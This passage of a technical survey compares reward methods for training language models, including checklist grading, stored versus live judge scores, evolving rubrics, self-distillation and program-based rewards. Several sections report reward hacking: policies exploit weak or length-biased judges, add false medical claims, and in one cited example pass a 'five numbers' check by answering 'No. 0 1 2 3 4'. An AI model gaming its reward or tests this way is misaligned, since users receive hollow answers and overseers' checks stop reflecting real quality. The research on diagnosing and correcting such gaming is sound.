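| None (before training) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Plain judge | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklists (RLCF) | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

RLCF was the only method that did not lower any of these scores, though its gain on strict IFEval was negligible. Skywork was better for general helpfulness. The comparison with the plain judge is the most informative, because the same model graded the same responses but without checklists. Training on the plain judge's scores made the policy worse on all five tests.

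One example suggests why. A user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. The plain judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a garbled mixture of languages. With the checklist, the same judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0.

How the checklists were written also mattered. When the 72-billion-parameter model wrote them from the instruction alone, the trained policy scored 72.8 on FollowBench, compared with 75.3 when the model also saw responses that might fail. RLCF was also less effective for a model without earlier instruction training. Starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 51.7 on FollowBench, while ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat reached 55.8.

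Checklist scores nevertheless did worse on RewardBench than the specialized reward models:

| Scorer | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklists | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

A developer who chose the scorer by RewardBench accuracy would have picked Skywork, and the policy would have become worse at following detailed constraints. The low safety score is still a limitation, and the researchers say RLCF is not a substitute for safety training.

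### When grading in advance saves money

Grading the RLCF responses took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and training took about 3 hours on the same number. Grading therefore used almost all of the computing time, even though no judge ran during training.

Taking fewer scores per criterion shortened the grading:

| Scores per criterion | Grading time (hours) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 92 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 5 | 40 |
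| 3 | 32 |

Going from 25 scores to 3 cut the number of scores by 88% but the time by only 65%, probably because the judge has to read the instruction and response no matter how many scores it gives. Policies trained with fewer scores did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but their gains on FollowBench were less consistent, especially for constraints on content and situation.

Whether scoring in advance takes less compute than live grading depends on how often the developer reuses the scores. RLCF used 25 scores for each of two responses, so it needed 50 judgments per criterion for every prompt. The medical GRPO runs by Rezaei and colleagues graded 80 responses per prompt, which would require 80 judgments per criterion if the judge scored each criterion separately.

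| Training runs | Stored, 25 scores | Stored, 3 scores | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6 | 80 |
| 5 | 50 | 6 | 400 |
| 20 | 50 | 6 | 1,600 |

Storing 25 scores saves little in a single run, but over twenty runs it cuts the number of judgments by 97%. The first RLCF run took about 95 hours, and each further run on the same pairs would take 3.

Developers normally need repeated runs to try different learning rates, penalties and filters. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of their four methods. With a live judge, each of those runs would have needed new grades.

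The 50 stored judgments score two responses precisely, while the 80 live ones give rough scores to 80 responses, most of which the policy wrote after training began. A developer who switches to a different policy can still reuse the stored scores, but the scored responses will be less similar to what the new policy writes.

Grading in advance also removes the time pressure on the judge. When Xu and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model on stored pairs, they used 16 computing nodes for training and none for a judge. In a later stage with live grading, they reserved 16 nodes for the judge alone. To keep that stage fast, they replaced the 235-billion-parameter judge with a 27-billion-parameter one and had it rate only helpfulness. The smaller judge was newer and did at least as well on preference benchmarks, so they probably lost little in this case.

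### What developers can do with stored scores

When responses are scored in advance, training does not have to wait for the judge, so developers can average many scores per response. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found that small judges gain the most from averaging. On RewardBench 2, combining averaging with task-specific criteria raised accuracy by up to 13.5 points, to 85.8%.

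In one respect, averaging matters more for stored scores than for live ones. A live judge's random errors largely cancel out, but the policy learns from a stored score's random error again in every pass through the data and every later run.

But developers can look for such mistakes before training. They can repeat calls that returned unreadable output, check whether long responses score suspiciously well, and have a second judge grade a sample. When Xu and colleagues examined their 6.2 million scored responses, they found correlations between 0.84 and 0.92 among the four aspects. The judge was measuring nearly the same thing four times, so they decided they could rate only helpfulness in the live stage. They also published the scored responses, so other researchers can build different pairs without paying for the grading again.

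People can also correct stored scores. A physician could spend a week reviewing the pairs where two judges disagree, and every later run would benefit from the corrections. A physician could not check live scores this way, because that would mean reading 2,000 responses between two training steps.

Stored scores also stay the same when a provider changes or retires the judge. If two runs use the same pairs and differ only in penalty strength, a change in grading cannot explain the difference between the policies.

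### When the policy writes something new

Training moves the policy away from the responses the judge has graded. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, responses became almost three times as long. The developer could not have determined from scores for the original responses whether the added text was any good.

DPO can even push the policy towards ungraded responses, because its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the better and worse responses change relative to each other. Suppose each starts at 1%. If the better response falls to 0.8% and the worse one to 0.1%, the loss improves even though the better response has become less likely. The lost 1.1 percentage points go to other responses, which may never have been graded. Matrenok and colleagues argue that QRPO reduces this drift because it gives each response a fixed target, so a response with a high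 quantile has to become more likely. But a target for one response does not determine how likely a very different response should be.

If the policy starts to add self-praise or invent sources during training, the stored scores can penalize this only if some of the graded responses did the same. To detect the change, the developer has to grade new responses, either with a reward model that runs during training or by pausing from time to time to have the judge score a fresh batch.

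## Experiments comparing feedback prepared in advance with live feedback

Grading a fresh batch of responses from time to time is a compromise between storing every score in advance and grading every response live. Researchers at Meta tested how often the responses have to be refreshed. Other teams graded live throughout and tested whether the rubric has to change during training. These are separate questions because a developer can grade new responses with an old rubric.

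### How often to refresh the responses

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. A copy of the model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a training pair. The researchers varied only how often they synced the copy with the model being trained. They synced it after every training step in online training, every few steps in semi-online training, and never in offline training, where all responses therefore came from the original model.

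The chat experiment used 1,000 real user prompts and up to 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, so a full run went through the prompts 48 times. The experiment also included a policy trained with GRPO, which used fresh responses at every update. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o, judged the results. AlpacaEval scores are length-adjusted win rates.

| Training | AlpacaEval (GPT-4-1106) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4-1106) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
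|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, online | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The paper's own headings for these columns are out of order. The order here follows the format of the error margins and another table in the paper.)

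With GPT-4-1106 as the judge, offline DPO achieved a little under half of the gain from online DPO, while refreshing every ten updates achieved at least 97% of it. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online training perform about equally well. But on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o, refreshing every ten updates lost about a third of the online gain. The difference of 7.4 points is well outside the error margins, but those margins cover only variation in the test, and another training run might have turned out differently.

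In mathematics, where a program checked the answers, refreshing could be much rarer:

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, online | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Chat training was too unstable with 100 updates between refreshes. There were only 1,000 prompts, so the policy would have gone through all of them three times in that interval.

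The chat rewards came from Athene-RM-8B, a trained reward model, so applying the result to language model judges is an inference, though a plausible one because DPO uses only the order of two responses. But a policy that trains on fresh responses can also keep learning to exploit new flaws in the scorer. Athene-RM-8B tends to score long responses higher, and responses grew longer in the online and semi-online runs. The researchers limited this effect by choosing the version of each policy with the best length-adjusted reward. The online chat policy's score on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, also fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

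### Why offline training falls behind

All the DPO runs for chat used the same prompts, reward model and settings, so the gap between them most likely comes from the age of the responses. As training proceeds, the stored responses become less like the policy's own.

In the acidosis example, the pair A and D teaches the policy to state the dose. Once the policy does so reliably, DPO gives the pair little weight, because the policy already favours A. Suppose the policy's answers now state the dose but not how fast to give it. If no stored pair differs on that point, further training on the file cannot correct the omission. A refreshed copy of the policy would write two new responses that both state the dose, and if only one also gives the rate, the scorer could prefer it.

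This may also explain why a delay of ten updates does little harm in most of the tests. The policy changes only slightly in that time, so its copy still makes mostly the same mistakes.

### What periodic refreshing saves

Periodic refreshing mainly saves waiting time. If the copy stays the same for ten updates, a developer can generate and grade the responses to all 320 prompts in parallel. This leaves time to repeat a slow or failed judge call without stalling an update. The developer could also use every GPU for generation and grading and then switch them all to training, so that judge GPUs would not sit idle as they did in the video experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the benefit to grow with the interval and with the size of the model, but they give no timings.

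Refreshing the copy after every tenth update instead of every update does not change the number of judgments. Each update still needs newly graded responses to 32 prompts, so 1,500 updates need 48,000 graded groups. To reduce that number, the developer would have to train on the same graded responses several times, as offline training does.

### Refreshing with a language model judge

Guo and colleagues had already proposed DPO with live feedback from a language model in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024). Xu, Liu and colleagues provide more recent evidence in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their system, Rubric-ARM, has two models with 8 billion parameters. One writes a rubric for the prompt, and the other uses it to pick the better of two responses. The researchers trained the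 models in turn, rewarding both when the choice matched a known preference.

They then used Rubric-ARM to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways:

- **DPO once.** The policy wrote two responses per prompt, and Rubric-ARM labelled the pair. The researchers kept only pairs that got the same verdict in both orders.
- **Iterative DPO.** They repeated the sampling, labelling and training for several rounds.
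- **GRPO.** The judge compared each new response with the one the policy writes when sampling is switched off. It did so in both orders, and the reward was the share of wins.

| Training | IFEval (average) | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval (length-adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| DPO once | 80.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 |
| Iterative DPO | 80.8 | 52.0 | 44.0 |
| GRPO | 81.0 | 56.2 | 44.8 |

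The methods rank in the same order as at Meta, but the gap is much smaller. A single round of DPO achieved 73% of GRPO's length-adjusted gain, and iterative DPO achieved 91%. On IFEval, the three methods hardly differ. The GRPO results come from a separate experiment that Xu and colleagues did not design as a comparison with DPO, so differences in the training setup may also have affected the gap.

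The benefit of training on fresh responses also depends on how well they are labeled. On WildBench, a test based on real user requests, further rounds of DPO raised the score from 53.7 to 55.7 with labels from Rubric-ARM. The score rose only from 53.6 to 54.0 with Rubric-RM, an earlier rubric-based judge, and fell from 50.5 to 49.7 with checklist feedback (RLCF).

### Drawing new criteria from pairs of responses

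In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei and colleagues give an example of what criteria written in advance can miss. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility.

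Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria during training:

1. The current policy and a comparison model each write eight responses to the prompt. The comparison model is either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs, each with one response from either model. It looks for differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Its instructions forbid criteria that are not based on one of the two responses.
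3. A further call removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the policy's responses against the original and the new criteria together.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the update from an incomplete rubric differs from the update from the complete one by at most the total weight of the missing criteria, times a factor that depends only on the policy. Adding a missing criterion lowers this bound. But the proof assumes that the added criterion belongs in the ideal rubric, and o3-mini's criteria are not guaranteed to belong there.

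They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on general prompts and on expert science prompts. The rubric scores in the table come from new prompts with fixed, human-written rubrics.

| Feedback during training | General rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval (length-adjusted) | Arena-Hard | Expert rubric score | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
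| Plain judge score | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 36.7 | 34.5 |
| Fixed model-written rubrics | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 37.1 | 36.6 |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus the same general criteria for every prompt | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
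| OnlineRubrics, compared with the untrained policy | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

Compared with fixed human-written rubrics, OnlineRubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by up to 8.6 points but the length-adjusted win rate by at most 3.5, so longer responses probably explain part of the gain. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA Diamond amounts to about four questions. Replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised the general rubric score by 2.2 points, and adding live criteria then raised it by another 2.2.

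OnlineRubrics also differs from the fixed rubrics in more than the age of its criteria. It has more criteria, and o3-mini wrote the extra ones after reading actual responses. Either difference could help even if the rubric then stayed the same for the rest of training.

### What the new criteria cost

Eight comparisons and one call to remove duplicates add nine calls per prompt at every step, and each comparison includes two full responses. The general rubrics average 10.4 criteria, so adding eight more criteria also increases the grading work by about three quarters if the judge checks each one separately.

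Ding and colleagues measured the additional calls and training time that a lighter version required. Each step of their runs had 8 prompts with 4 responses each, which took 32 calls with fixed rubrics. By their count, the lighter version added one call per prompt, for a total of 40, and training took 42.7 hours instead of 33.9. Nine additional calls per prompt would have brought the total to 104.

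The extra calls did not improve scores in Ding and colleagues' experiment. On the hardest HealthBench prompts, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 20.47 with fixed human-written rubrics and 20.23 with their version of OnlineRubrics. A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 15.82 with the fixed rubrics but only 5.92 with OnlineRubrics, far below its score of 12.62 before training. They trained each policy only once. Their version also kept adding criteria to a growing pool, while the published algorithm restarts from the original rubric at each step, so the low score may not reflect the original method. Training a rubric generator alongside the policy produced higher scores, 22.97 for the larger policy and 20.80 for the smaller one, but took 60.5 hours.

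### Evolving rubrics for research agents

Fixed criteria can also fall short when the policy searches the web, because it may find relevant facts that the rubric's author did not know. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 read search results for each question and wrote initial criteria, which stayed in the rubric throughout. At every training step, GPT-4.1 then read all the responses to a question and the material the policy had found, and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded newly found facts, and others penalized faults such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.

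To keep the rubric short, the software deletes new criteria on which all responses score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. This suits GRPO, but a criterion that the judge grades erratically also has a wide spread, so the software may keep some criteria because their scores are noisy.

Without the evolving criteria, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. Changing the source of the fixed criteria had an effect of about the same size. In shorter runs without evolving criteria, the starting model averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks. Training raised the average to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory, and 56.7 with criteria based on search results.

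The method does not depend on a strong judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model the policy was built from, both wrote the criteria and graded the responses, the average rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 58.3 after 1,000 steps. With the two GPT-4.1 models, it rose to 59.6.

### Replacing only the criteria that no longer help

*DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, shows how quickly a fixed rubric can stop distinguishing between responses. With fixed rubrics, the average reward reached the mid-90s (out of 100) within about 25 steps and stayed there. With rubrics that changed during training, the reward averaged 66.9 and 74.2 in two settings, because the rubric generator searched for criteria that at least one response was likely to fail.

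But changing a rubric can remove criteria that still work. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write video scripts and averaged the results over four training runs per method. GPT-5.4 scored the scripts on twelve fixed measures.

| Rubric during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 63.66 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted to scripts | 70.37 |
| Meta Policy Optimization, which revises a shared rubric | 71.61 |
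| Fixed, one rubric per prompt | 71.98 |
| Fixed, one rubric per type of video | 72.81 |
| RARE | 75.80 |

Both fixed rubrics did better than the two existing methods for changing rubrics. RARE changes less, replacing a criterion only when every response in the group gets full marks on it. Removing such a criterion hardly changes the current advantages. The judge then grades the same responses on the replacement, which requires another call.

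Replacement criteria that penalized a flaw seen in the current scripts led to the score of 75.80, compared with 73.96 for those that rewarded a desirable quality. A replaced requirement no longer affects the reward, so the policy could start to violate it again, but Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still largely met the earlier requirements.

GPT-5.4 wrote the fixed rubrics in this experiment after reading scripts by the untrained policy, so they drew on more information than usual. The researchers adapted the other methods themselves and may have tuned them less carefully than RARE. Blind human comparisons supported RARE's advantage over fixed rubrics.

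### Newer criteria or better ones?

If a changing rubric produces a better policy, the benefit may come from the changes themselves or from the quality of the final rubric. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations. In its system, language models analyse the responses at each step, store their findings, and revise the rubric using recent and older findings. After a complete run, the researchers trained the original policy again, using the final rubric unchanged from the start.

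| Rubric | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric, fixed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 35.2 | 57.1 |
| Revised without stored findings | 39.1 | 33.9 | 35.3 | 57.4 |
| Final rubric, fixed | 40.9 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 59.9 |
| Revised throughout (AMARIS) | 41.2 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 60.3 |

The fixed final rubric recovered more than 80% of the gain on each of these tests. The remaining differences are at most 0.4 points, less than the variation Wu and colleagues found when they tested the same policy repeatedly. Most of the benefit therefore came from better criteria, and a developer could pay for the revisions in one run and reuse the final rubric in later ones. The rubric might work less well for a different policy, which may make different mistakes.

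Training doesn't have to wait for rubric revisions either. When it waited for each revision, a run took about 146 hours. When the revisions ran in the background and training could use a rubric one version old, a run took about 80 hours, 5% longer than with a fixed rubric, and scores stayed within 0.4 points. The revisions still used 2.7 million tokens per step.

Other experiments found larger losses from fixed rubrics. In *MetaRubric* (2026), freezing both the criteria and their weights lowered scores by 3.17 points on the hard HealthBench prompts and by 4.40 on questions about dental X-rays. In *Using Experience Twice* (2026), agents completed 4.80 percentage points fewer tasks when the policy wrote all the rubrics before training. That method uses rubrics to adjust the advantages of individual tokens, not to supply the reward, so the result may not apply to judges.

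The same work shows that rubrics generated during training are not always better than rubrics written in advance. The full method generates several candidate rubrics during training and picks those that agree best with the reward. When candidates were picked at random instead, one model completed 59.6% of tasks, higher than the 58.2% it completed with rubrics written in advance, but the other completed 69.9%, lower than its 72.25%.

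A developer can also revise the rubric only occasionally. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains agents to predict court judgments, keeps the rubric's criteria and weights fixed while it updates the policy, then revises them using the new policy's searches before the next round. All scores within a round therefore follow the same standard. This schedule would fit well with semi-online training, because the developer could revise the rubric when refreshing the copy of the policy that writes the responses.

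## Training from a rubric without any judge in the loop

All these methods of revising a rubric still need a judge to grade responses. But a rubric can guide training directly, because a language model usually writes a much better response when it can read the criteria. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI added the rubric to the prompt for four Qwen models, which raised the models' rubric scores by 31 to 46 percentage points. On medical prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 33% to 78%. The method trains a model to write more as it would with the rubric, even when the rubric is not in the prompt.

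### How rubric-guided self-distillation works

Each training step has three parts:

1. The policy writes one response to the prompt, without the rubric.
2. A frozen copy of the original model receives the prompt, the rubric and an instruction to meet the criteria without mentioning them. It then reads the policy's response and, at each position, gives a probability for every possible next token. It writes no text of its own, so a single pass over the response is enough.
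3. The algorithm compares these probabilities with the policy's own and updates the policy to bring them closer together.

Suppose the policy's answer about the acidosis patient has reached the words "give about". The policy assigns "150" a probability of 20%, while the frozen copy, whose context includes the dose criterion, assigns it 70%. The update raises the policy's probability for "150" and changes little where the two already agree. GRPO would apply the same advantage to every token in the response.

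The loss is the average difference between the two sets of probabilities over all T positions in the response:

loss = (1/T) × Σ D(Pₜ, Qₜ)

- Pₜ = π(next token | prompt, response so far)
- Qₜ = π₀(next token | prompt, rubric, response so far)

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the frozen copy. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q. It is zero when P and Q are identical. Rezaei and colleagues clip the divergence to limit the effect of very large differences. The loss does not compare responses with each other, so one response per prompt is enough.

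The method needs an adjustment for reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before the final answer. When Qwen3 models could see a medical rubric, 70–73% of their reasoning traces referred to it openly (for example, "That's criterion 2"), despite the instruction not to. Training the policy to match the frozen copy's reasoning would teach it to cite criteria it cannot see. Rezaei and colleagues therefore left the reasoning tokens out of the loss, which improved scores by 2 to 4 points.

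The frozen copy can also be given something other than a fixed rubric. Replacing the rubric with a model response written using it lowered the trained policies' scores by 2 to 3 points, probably because one response covers only some of the criteria. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* first trains a model to write the rubrics given to the frozen copy. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) uses written feedback from GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier attempt at the same task, with the current policy in place of the frozen copy.

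### Results compared with GRPO

Rezaei and colleagues trained four models on medical and science prompts from RubricHub. Their GRPO runs sampled 16 responses per prompt and used GPT-4o-mini to judge them, which took about a million calls in medicine alone. GPT-5.4 graded the trained models on RubricHub, HealthBench and ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions with rubrics. Each table cell gives the gain in points with GRPO, then with self-distillation.

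| Policy | RubricHub, medicine | HealthBench | RubricHub, science | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.6 / 8.0 | 4.7 / 4.3 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 11.3 / 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4 / 11.9 | 9.4 / 6.6 | 3.9 / 3.5 | 9.7 / 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 5.3 / 7.5 | 3.4 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 3.8 | 1.5 / 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 4.0 / 7.9 | 1.8 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 4.3 | 1.7 / 3.2 |

Self-distillation gained an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, while GRPO gained 5.9 and 4.5. Each method did better in eight of the 16 comparisons. Nearly all the results come from single training runs, so the differences in the averages are too small to favor either method.

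The table uses each policy's best checkpoint on RubricHub, which favours GRPO on the Qwen2.5 models because its scores fell afterwards. By the end of training, the 7-billion-parameter GRPO policy had lost 1.3 points in medicine and 2.7 in science. The self-distilled Qwen2.5 policies ended within 0.8 points of their peaks.

Self-distillation matches GRPO with a weak judge, but not always with a strong one. Rezaei and colleagues first ran GRPO with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge that policies exploited in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues. When they replaced it with GPT-OSS-120B, GRPO matched self-distillation on medical prompts (36.7 for GRPO and 36.8 for self-distillation) and clearly beat it on science prompts (39.2 and 35.9).

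### Response length and false claims

The Qwen2.5 policies trained with GRPO and GPT-4o-mini wrote responses 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the self-distilled policies at their best checkpoints, and 1.6 to 2.3 times as long by the end of training. The reasoning models showed no consistent difference in length.

To see what the extra text contained, Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract and check every medical claim in the Qwen2.5-7B policy's responses to 300 HealthBench prompts.

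| Training | Claims per response | False claims per response | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 4.8 | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 17.3 | 45.1% |
| Self-distillation | 25.8 | 9.1 | 35.1% |

The GRPO policy also made more correct claims, about 21 per response compared with 17, but the increase in false claims was larger. GPT-5.4 checked the claims without searching for sources and counted oversimplified statements as false, so the absolute rates are uncertain, although the difference between the two methods is large.

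### How much of the rubric's benefit the policy keeps

Self-distillation transfers only a small part of the improvement that comes from showing the model the rubric, about 20% in medicine and 11% in science. These percentages are rough because different judges measured the two gains on different prompts. Some of the improvement probably cannot transfer. A model that reads "about 150 milliequivalents" in the rubric can copy the dose, but without the rubric it has to know the dose already.

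Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results for self-distillation alone in *RELAY*. They trained smaller Qwen3 models with a similar loss and compared them with GRPO policies trained using a newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-5.1 graded the results. The medicine and science columns show scores on new prompts from the training datasets.

| Training | Medicine, 1.7B | Medicine, 4B | Science, 1.7B | Science, 4B | HealthBench, 1.7B | HealthBench, 4B |
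|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 62.6 | 21.9 | 33.8 |
| Self-distillation | 40.2 | 56.1 | 49.3 | 63.3 | 18.8 | 29.2 |
| GRPO | 42.2 | 58.4 | 52.8 | 68.4 | 23.9 | 39.5 |
| Both (RELAY) | 46.8 | 64.4 | 57.0 | 69.8 | 29.3 | 42.6 |

Self-distillation alone did worse than GRPO everywhere and lowered the HealthBench scores. Combining the two methods did best. The combined method applies the frozen copy's guidance to responses with above-average scores and to low-scoring responses whose advantage is zero, which give GRPO no training signal. Once the distillation loss stops falling quickly, training continues with GRPO alone. The combined method improves on live grading but still needs a judge throughout training.

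### Turning criteria into programs

A developer can also have a language model write grading programs before training. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposed this for evaluation in general. *Codifying the Judge* develops the idea further, with 80 Python functions that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote based on ten general criteria. A function for coherence, for example, measures how much the vocabulary shifts between parts of a response and deducts points if the text breaks off.

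The system keeps only the best functions, fewer than 20 in all. Each function picks one of two responses or abstains, and a statistical model gives more weight to the functions it estimates to be more accurate. On five sets of preference data, the functions together picked the preferred response 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. They were about as accurate as a judge with 13 billion parameters and 47 times as fast.

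These functions measure features of the text that may have little to do with its quality. In a test that altered one of two equally good responses, added formatting such as lists and emojis changed 23.1% of the functions' verdicts, and unsupported citations changed 20.3%. Unlike with language model judges, the order of the responses never affected the verdict.

Developers can read and repair a scoring program. After a coding agent removed the program's bonuses for lists and headings, formatting changed only 13.7% of verdicts, although the formatted response then won slightly more often overall. But a policy could also discover such bonuses during training, which the experiment did not test.

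General functions cannot check facts specific to one prompt. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) therefore uses a language model to write separate programs for each search topic. The programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did and cost less than $0.50 per topic. That is cheap for a topic with thousands of documents, but rubric training has thousands of prompts with relatively few responses each. At $0.50 per prompt, programs for the 12,519 medical prompts would cost about $6,300, far more than the $940 estimated earlier for judging the whole GRPO run, so they would save money only if reused over several runs.

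The researchers also leave resistance to keyword stuffing for future work. A program for the acidosis rubric could look for "150" near "milliequivalents", but it might also accept a response that warns against this dose.

### What happens when programs supply the reward

Programs work best for checking requirements about form, such as a word limit or a required keyword, but even then a policy can meet the requirement without properly answering the question. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was asked to include exactly five numbers in an explanation. It answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check.

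They then trained five model configurations with program checks as the only reward. The average share of responses that met the constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Their remedy, CALIF, also works without a judge. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. The software then calculates how probable each answer is, per token, given only the request. These two values set a lower and an upper limit for the responses written during training:

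- Below the lower limit, a response receives only the program's reward, because it may not answer the request.
- Between the limits, it also receives a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint.
- Above the upper limit, it receives nothing. Without this rule, the policy learned to repeat predictable phrases.

With CALIF, 34.6% of responses met the constraints and the quality rating was 4.59. The policy kept its quality but lost more than half of the gain in meeting constraints.

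Many requirements have no programmatic check, a limitation that *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) acknowledges in its own training method. Developers therefore often combine programs with a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), each criterion has a label that sends it to either a program or a language model.

*VerIF* (2025) tested how much language model checks and program checks each contribute to training a policy to follow instructions. Removing the language model's checks lowered the policy's score from 84.5 to 74.7 on IFEval, even though programs do all the grading on that test, and from 72 to 59 on CFBench, another test of following constraints. Two variants without program checks each lost less.

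### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

If a prompt has a trusted answer, the policy's own probabilities can supply the reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning, the software adds the reference answer, and the reward is the probability that the policy gives to that answer:

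reward = π(reference answer | prompt, reasoning)

One example is the question of whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. If the policy gives the correct answer, "ethanol", a probability of 80% after one line of reasoning and 30% after another, VeriFree's rewards are 0.8 and 0.3. A program that checked sampled answers would give the first line a reward of 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree removes the noise from sampling the answer. The averages match only if a single wording counts as correct.

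The update makes reasoning that earns a high reward more likely. It also trains the policy to give the reference answer, and weights this training by the same reward. Without the weight, the policy would learn to write the correct answer, 6, even after reasoning that led to 7.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues compared VeriFree with training on verdicts from a specialized verifier model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen3-8B-Base's score rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the verifier. For two smaller models, the two methods' scores differed by at most half a point. All the reference answers used in training were shorter than seven tokens.

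Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens makes the reward sensitive to a single unexpected word. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens. If the first token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product becomes five times as large, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. *RLPR* therefore uses the average, subtracts the value that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero.

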